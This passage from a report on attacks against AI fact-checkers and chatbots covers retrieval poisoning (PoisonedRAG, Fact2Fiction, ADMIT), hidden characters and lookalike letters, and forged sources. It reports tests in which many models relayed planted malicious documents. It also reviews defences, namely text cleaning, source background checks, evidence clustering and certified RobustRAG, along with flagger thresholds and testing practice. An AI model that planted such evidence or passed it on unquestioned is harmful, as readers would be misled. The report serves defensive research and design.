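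Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers in NewsGuard's tests doubled in a year. During that year, developers trained chatbots to refuse fewer questions and let them search the web. A chatbot that answers more questions will get more of them wrong even if nobody plants false information online, although web access also means it can draw on planted pages.

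Full Fact's test shows the ordinary errors chatbots make about claims that are still spreading. From February 2026, its reporters wrote neutral questions about claims they were checking, of the kind a reader might ask, and put them to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing and again afterwards. Full Fact lists 33 errors from before publication and six from after, and a single entry can cover up to four models. It doesn't say how many answers were correct, so the list gives no error rate.

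In the second round of questions, all the models that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected themselves once Full Fact's article was online. In other cases, Grok and Gemini models cited the fact-check when they changed their answer. Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. In the one new error, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

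These results fit the idea that many errors come from a temporary lack of good sources. They also show how much influence a single trusted page can have. The models were right to rely on Full Fact's articles, but a forged fact-check that ranked as high in the search results might have just as much influence.

To prove that manipulation caused a wrong answer, an investigator must show that somebody planted the material, that the system retrieved it, and that the answer would have been different without it. Laboratory tests such as SearchGEO can show all three because they run the same question with and without the forgery. Outside the laboratory, investigators can usually establish only some of them.

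Two cases come fairly close to this kind of manipulation. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video made to look like the magazine's work. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly said there were no such reports, but added a false story about the King interfering in the city's affairs. It linked to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks. But the people who made the video and the articles were probably trying to fool human viewers and readers, not chatbots.

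### How AI answers affect readers

The harm from a manipulated answer depends on whether people believe what chatbots tell them. Early results suggested that AI fact-checks did little good overall. In an experiment that DeVerna and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in December 2024, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, although the chatbot correctly identified most of the false headlines. Fact-checks written by people did improve that ability.

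That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was far weaker than current ones and could not search the web. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies, despite the partisan split over Grok.

Telling people that AI was involved in a fact-check does not generally seem to make it less persuasive. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three online experiments with 3,978 people. Some read fact-checks attributed to people, and others read fact-checks that AI had supposedly written or retrieved. Fact-checks still helped participants tell true from false when they were told about the AI. A label saying that AI wrote an answer is therefore unlikely to protect many readers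 from a manipulated one.

Readers' responses may depend on how the checker explains its verdicts. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people might trust AI more than a human fact-checker because it is good at spotting tell-tale features of fake news, or less because they think it lacks the judgement to corroborate evidence. The experiment compares human and AI checkers that rely on evidence, rely on features of the story or give no explanation. This difference also affects which attacks can work, since planted evidence can fool only a checker that consults evidence.

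Better models increase both the benefits of these systems and the risk from manipulation. People who learn from experience that a chatbot is usually right have good reason to believe its next answer, so an attacker who controls that answer benefits from the trust built by the earlier correct ones. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model successfully argued for conspiracy theories, which suggests that persuasive answers can lead people to false beliefs as well as true ones.

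In most of these experiments, participants read a fact-check that the researchers had assigned to them. On X, many people see an answer that somebody else requested and perhaps selected from many attempts. Readers don't know what that person asked, how many times they asked, or what the chatbot's other answers were. An experiment could show readers a single favourable answer and tell only half of them that it was the most favourable of a hundred. If both groups believed it equally, repeated querying would be a serious threat even with very accurate systems.

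## Defences and design choices for each use

Readers can rarely tell when a verdict has been manipulated, so the system and its operators must provide most of the protection. Each defence addresses only some attacks. For example, a system that removes invisible characters and checks websites' reputations can still be misled by a forged laboratory report or a false edit to a respected encyclopedia.

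### Cleaning the text

Lookalike letters and invisible characters are the easiest attack to undo, because the words stay intact for a human reader. Software can replace the lookalikes and remove the invisible characters before the text reaches the retriever or verifier. Recent tests of this defence come from research on detectors of AI-written text, which are vulnerable to the same attacks. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cleaning restored 97% of documents exactly after an attack had filled them with invisible characters.

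Defending against lookalike letters takes more than the standard conversion called NFKC, which does not turn a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), an attack with lookalikes fooled a detector 41% of the time both before and after NFKC. An explicit table of lookalikes and their Latin equivalents cut that to 2%.

Cleaning can also remove too much. *Attacking Only Half the Data* found that the full official list of confusable characters removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, against 61.8% for a short, hand-picked table, but the full list also caused four of nine detectors to flag more human writing as AI-generated. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) warns that deleting every invisible character can break emoji and Indic scripts, so a checker for Hindi claims needs a narrower filter.

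Web pages can also contain hidden text in their code. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) recommends removing it and allowing a model to answer only from passages it can cite. The system may then miss some genuine evidence and leave more questions unanswered. Neither kind of cleaning helps against a fluent false sentence or a paraphrase that omits the important fact.

### Independent sources

Searching several sources makes a fact harder to hide, since camouflaging failed against KGAT when the genuine sentences stayed in the collection.

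Several sources also help against planting, provided that they don't share their errors. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any one source, and the system follows the majority of three. The chance of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If all three sources repeat the same press release, the chance is 10% again, so counting websites is not enough. In the SearchGEO tests on Gemini 3 Flash, three forged sites that seemed to agree were about twice as effective as one. A system should look for copied wording, shared owners and a common original source before treating two pages as separate evidence.

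### Source criticism

Historians and journalists ask who produced a document, and why, before they rely on it. Most fact-checking software skips this step, called source criticism. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, proposed that software write a short background check on each source. A typical check covers a publisher's owners, editorial practices, political orientation and factual record. The dataset for this task contains 6,709 checks derived from Media Bias / Fact Check, a website run by volunteers. Language models wrote much better checks when they could search for information, and the checks helped both human readers and models that retrieve documents. *MEDIAREF* (2026) adds a public store of material for writing the checks.

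*Attacks by Content*, also by Schlichtkrull, tested how much such information could help. It used 60 fictional scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, an AI agent researching something for a user found a malicious document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary. Each of 19 models was tested on every scenario four times: with no help, with a sentence refuting the document, with a critical background check on its source, and with both. The table gives the share of malicious documents that five of the models included in their summaries.

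| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

Without a source warning or a fact-check, the 19 models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. With both, the range was 0% to 31.7%, and every model except Command R+ was at 10% or below. The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models. Larger models did not consistently pass on fewer documents than smaller ones. Fake charities were the hardest case, and the models passed on nearly all of them when given neither the warning nor the fact-check.

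These results show that models can use good advice. They don't show that a system can produce the advice while under attack, because Schlichtkrull supplied it for each scenario and it was always sound. Suppose a real system came up with sound help for three documents in four, which is close to the accuracy of a good 2026 agent on AVeriTeC claims, and with nothing useful for the rest. GPT-4.1 would then pass on

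0.75 × 6.7% + 0.25 × 90% ≈ 28%

An attacker who planted a false fact-check or a flattering profile of the source could push that higher. Every document in the experiment was also malicious, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show how many honest documents the same warnings would block if the warnings were wrong.

The main drawback of judging sources by reputation is that it can block honest documents. The residents who test their own tap water might publish the results on a week-old website, and a list of trusted publishers would favour the company's twenty-year-old site. *Attacks by Content* notes that journalists have rated male sources as more credible than female ones, and that a system which learns such biases could systematically exclude marginalised people.

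A site's reputation can also pass to a new owner. Qazi and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could get malicious content into widely used datasets for under $60, partly by buying expired web domains. A background check should therefore record when a site last changed owner. When a source is unknown, it is better to look for confirmation than to discard the evidence.

### Comparing the evidence

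A system can group the retrieved passages by content and compare the groups to keep the verifier from accepting a sentence just because it agrees with the claim. The system can also use these comparisons to guess which passages an attacker planted, but the available methods give opposite results.

GLAD, a filter by Qazi and colleagues, scores each of 20 retrieved sentences on how far its meaning is from the others and how unusual its vocabulary is, then discards the ten that stand out most. In tests it removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, while deleting ten at random would remove about half. On the dataset with six grades of truth, planted evidence cut one verifier's F1 score from 0.271 to 0.140, and GLAD brought it back to 0.236. With no attack, the filter changed scores by no more than the ordinary variation between runs.

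RAGDefender, an older defence, instead treats the densest cluster of similar passages as suspect. Its developers reported 94% accuracy, but it caught only 27% to 38% of these fluent forgeries, probably because the planted sentences were a minority and the densest cluster was mostly genuine evidence.

An attacker who knows which method a system uses can tailor the number and style of passages to it. GLAD was not tested against such an attacker, and Qazi and colleagues call that test the most pressing next step. They also planted sentences only in the verifier's training evidence, so GLAD has not yet been shown to protect a working system's searches.

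Another problem with treating agreement as suspicious is that honest sources agree about well-established facts. TRACE, described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), raises an alarm when the same few words strongly influence a model in several retrieved documents. In a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks on question-answering systems and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. False alarms rose to 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. That figure rests on only 17 questions, but an increase makes sense when honest sources agree.

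Another approach is to check a source's other claims. A search would have exposed the forged sentence that named Kim Jong Un as a host of a South Korean television show. The three planted sentences about the film *Soul Food* gave three different release dates, so comparing them would have exposed them too. Careful journalists do something similar, and the method doesn't depend on how many forgeries there are. However, it requires extra searches and works best on careless forgeries. Fact2Fiction coordinates its false answers so that they don't contradict one another, and a forger can also copy a genuine article and change only one detail.

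### What Fact2Fiction and ADMIT survived

He et al. tried three defences against Fact2Fiction, the attack that uses a system's published justifications. One checked a paraphrase of the claim instead of the original wording. Another split each set of retrieved passages into two clusters and dropped the denser one. The table shows how often the attacks reversed a correct verdict at the 1% poisoning budget.

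| System and attack | No defence | Paraphrased claim | Dense cluster removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 35.4% | 13.9% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 39.4% | 26.6% |

The remaining defence looked for unnatural phrasing, and Fact2Fiction's passages read too much like genuine ones for it to work.

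Clustering prevented about 40% of the reversals, so He and colleagues are too harsh on it when they conclude that current defences are ineffective. It did less to preserve correct verdicts overall. On DEFAME, the share of claims with any wrong verdict fell only from 55.8% to 47.2%, so many claims that escaped a reversal ended up unresolved instead. An unresolved verdict is an improvement for a chatbot that would otherwise endorse a falsehood, but it may be worthless to an automatic flagger that acts only on Refuted.

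Wu and colleagues tested a different set of defences against ADMIT, an attack that refines its passages using a stand-in fact-checker. In one, GPT-4o divided the ten retrieved passages, five of them planted, into clusters and took a vote among the clusters. In the other, they added a passage that the model wrote from what it had learned in training, and followed the most confident cluster. Both methods made the attack less successful but did not stop it. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a related defence, AstuteRAG, which also compares retrieved text with what the model learned in training. Such methods help little with local or very recent events that the training data did not cover.

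Detectors that used only the text did poorly. A classifier trained to spot fake news flagged 53 of 2,000 ADMIT passages, and the best of a range of anomaly detectors was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) concludes that current defences are insufficient against several newer attacks, including those that need only one document.

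### Guarantees against a few planted passages

All of those defences might fail against a cleverer attack. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, known as certified robustness. It uses a method called isolate-then-aggregate, in which the model answers from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer based on it but can't influence how the model reads the other passages.

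With a fixed set of verdicts, combining the answers can be a simple majority vote. If an attacker plants m passages among the k that the system retrieves, k − m genuine ones remain. The leading verdict is safe if

v₁ − v₂ > m

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two most popular verdicts among the remaining genuine passages. Even if every planted passage votes for the runner-up, it can't catch up.

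Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about a false claim. Five refute it, two support it, and the three lowest-ranked do neither. Each passage an attacker plants adds one vote for Supported and displaces the lowest-ranked genuine passage.

| Planted | Genuine votes left (Refuted, Supported, unsettled) | Final count, Refuted to Supported | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2, 2 | 5 to 3 | Yes |
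| 2 | 5, 2, 1 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 5, 2, 0 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 4 | 4, 2, 0 | 4 to 6 | No |

RobustRAG's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which most defences can't offer. With one planted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. Accuracy without an attack was 78% to 81%. For short free-text answers, where combining the responses is harder, the guaranteed share was 26% to 38%. That share fell to zero when half the passages were planted. RobustRAG was between 1.2 and 3.7 times slower than an ordinary system.

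These percentages describe a set of test questions. An operator can't use them to tell whether a new verdict is safe, because the calculation starts from passages known to be genuine. The operator also has to assume a limit on how many passages are planted, which is least believable on topics with few sources. For example, a search on lead in one town's water might return two independent pages and eight from the company.

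A further difficulty in fact-checking is that a claim often can't be checked without combining pieces of evidence. The claim about the Rodney King riots, for example, needs two sentences together. A model that reads them separately should answer Not Enough Information for each, while a planted passage written to settle the claim gets a definite vote. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o vote passage by passage, ADMIT's success rate rose by an average of 21.3 points. Half of the passages were planted, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the method can help an attacker when used outside its limits.

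Reading passages in small groups would help keep related evidence together. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, using groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy in normal use. But one planted passage can then corrupt a whole group, and there are fewer groups to outvote it.

### Automatic flaggers

A flagger needs a higher threshold for severe penalties than for mild ones. Let F be the harm of penalising a true post and M the harm of leaving a false one alone. If the score s is an accurate probability that the post is false, acting does less expected harm than waiting when

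s ≥ F / (F + M)

If wrongly removing a post is four times as harmful as missing a false one, the threshold for removal should be a 0.8 probability that the post is false. If a mistaken label does about as much harm as a missed falsehood, the threshold for labelling should be 0.5.

No threshold makes a poor classifier reliable. At a threshold of 0.5, the AI-text detector in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* misclassified 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. At 0.9999, it produced no false positives but caught only 1.2% of machine-written text. A high threshold is also weak protection against planted evidence, because an attacker can select the forgery that produces the verifier's highest confidence score. A platform should therefore require at least two independent sources before it removes anything automatically, and send the remaining high-scoring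 posts to a person for review.

Delay gives other people time to remove planted evidence. A flagger could ignore Wikipedia edits less than a day old, which would exclude most crude manipulation. It could also ignore pages that appeared after a claim began to spread. However, it would then miss official corrections to a breaking rumour, and a patient attacker could publish the evidence before spreading the claim. Delaying the penalty is riskier, because false posts do much of their damage in the first hours. A reasonable compromise is to label a post at once and remove it only after a second check with fresh evidence.

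For an appeal to be useful, a person must check the live sources rather than the copy that misled the software. If the appeal succeeds, the platform should correct the entry that its matching software uses, so that the correction also applies to other copies of the post. It should also keep the evidence behind each verdict so that people can later investigate whether someone planted it.

### Assistants to fact-checkers

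Professionals can catch a forgery if they have evidence to examine, so an assistant should show next to each document when the page first appeared, what has changed since, who owns the site and which other results derive from it. The page's history would be more useful than any confidence score for catching the false edit about Los Angeles County. The assistant should also list the searches it ran, which fact-checkers have asked for.

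Against flooding, a newsroom can protect part of its queue. In the earlier example, 200 convincing decoys cut the number of harmful claims that a network checked from 20 a day to 3.6. Suppose that staff find ten of the harmful claims through their own monitoring and reserve ten of the 40 daily checks for them. The other 30 checks go to a queue of ten harmful claims and 200 decoys, so the expected total is

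10 + 30 × 10 / 210 ≈ 11.4

This assumes that staff can find half of the harmful claims without the software, which is optimistic for a small team. Grouping copies of the same story also helps. If the 200 decoys are 20 stories in ten formats each, the network has only 40 different stories to check and can cover them all.

A reserved queue has its own bias towards whatever the staff already watch. Checking a few random claims that the software ranked low would reveal some of what it misses. X uses random selection for a similar reason when it compares a note's ratings with ratings that X itself requested.

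### Evidence pointers

A chatbot that finds conflicting evidence should show the conflict. In the tap water case, it might report that the company's tests found little lead, that a laboratory hired by residents found a lot, and that it could not find a result from the regulator. A planted page can still mislead people, but it can no longer determine the answer by itself, and residents learn whom to ask next.

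A fact-checking system should sometimes give no verdict. Wu and colleagues count an answer of Not Enough Information as a failed attack and say it may be a reasonable response to conflicting evidence. But it is a poor outcome when the genuine evidence was decisive, and it is what an attacker who hides documents wants. Abstention can also mislead readers. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, people became somewhat more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

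When a fact-checking system gives no verdict, it should explain why. Readers should react differently to "I found nothing on this", "the sources disagree" and "the only sources appeared yesterday", and "unsure" alone doesn't tell them which applies. If a page that used to confirm the claim has recently changed, the system should say so and show the older version, so that deleting evidence would draw attention to it.

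Operators would do better to publish the sources and reasons for a verdict but keep the exact search queries private, since knowing them would help an attacker get planted pages retrieved. Journalists and auditors can receive the full record. Fact2Fiction exploits the justification, but hiding it would give only modest protection, and people whose claims were wrongly refuted would not know what to contest.

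### Testing before deployment

Yajima and colleagues want developers to identify a system's risks before they release it, and their list of 32 risks is a reasonable place to start. The next step is to attack the complete system in the form people will use.

Testers should run the system on each claim at least twice, with and without the attack, so that they can subtract the mistakes it would have made anyway. They should report separately how many false claims became Supported, how many true claims became Refuted, and how many claims of each kind became unresolved.

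A test of a defence should use attackers who know the defence and have time to adapt to it. The attackers should have to get their pages into the search results themselves, and testers should count how many separate websites an attack needs as well as how many passages. The test claims should include local and breaking stories with few sources, in every language the system will serve, and harmful claims should count for more than trivial ones.

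The same test has to measure how much the defences worsen the system's performance when nobody is attacking, including lower accuracy, more abstentions, longer delays, and genuine evidence rejected because its source is new, small or unfamiliar. A defence that blocks every forgery by trusting only a few large publishers would fail this part of the test.

The final measurement depends on the use:

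- **For a flagger**, testers should count how many posts the platform wrongly hides or leaves up, how many people see them in the meantime, and how long an appeal takes to restore every copy.
- **For an assistant**, professional fact-checkers should work with a manipulated version under a realistic deadline. Testers can then record the errors they publish, the harmful claims they never see and the hours they lose.
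- **For an evidence pointer**, members of the public should say what they believe, and what they would share, after reading manipulated answers, including answers that somebody selected from many attempts.

Small tests can make a system look safer than it is. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.
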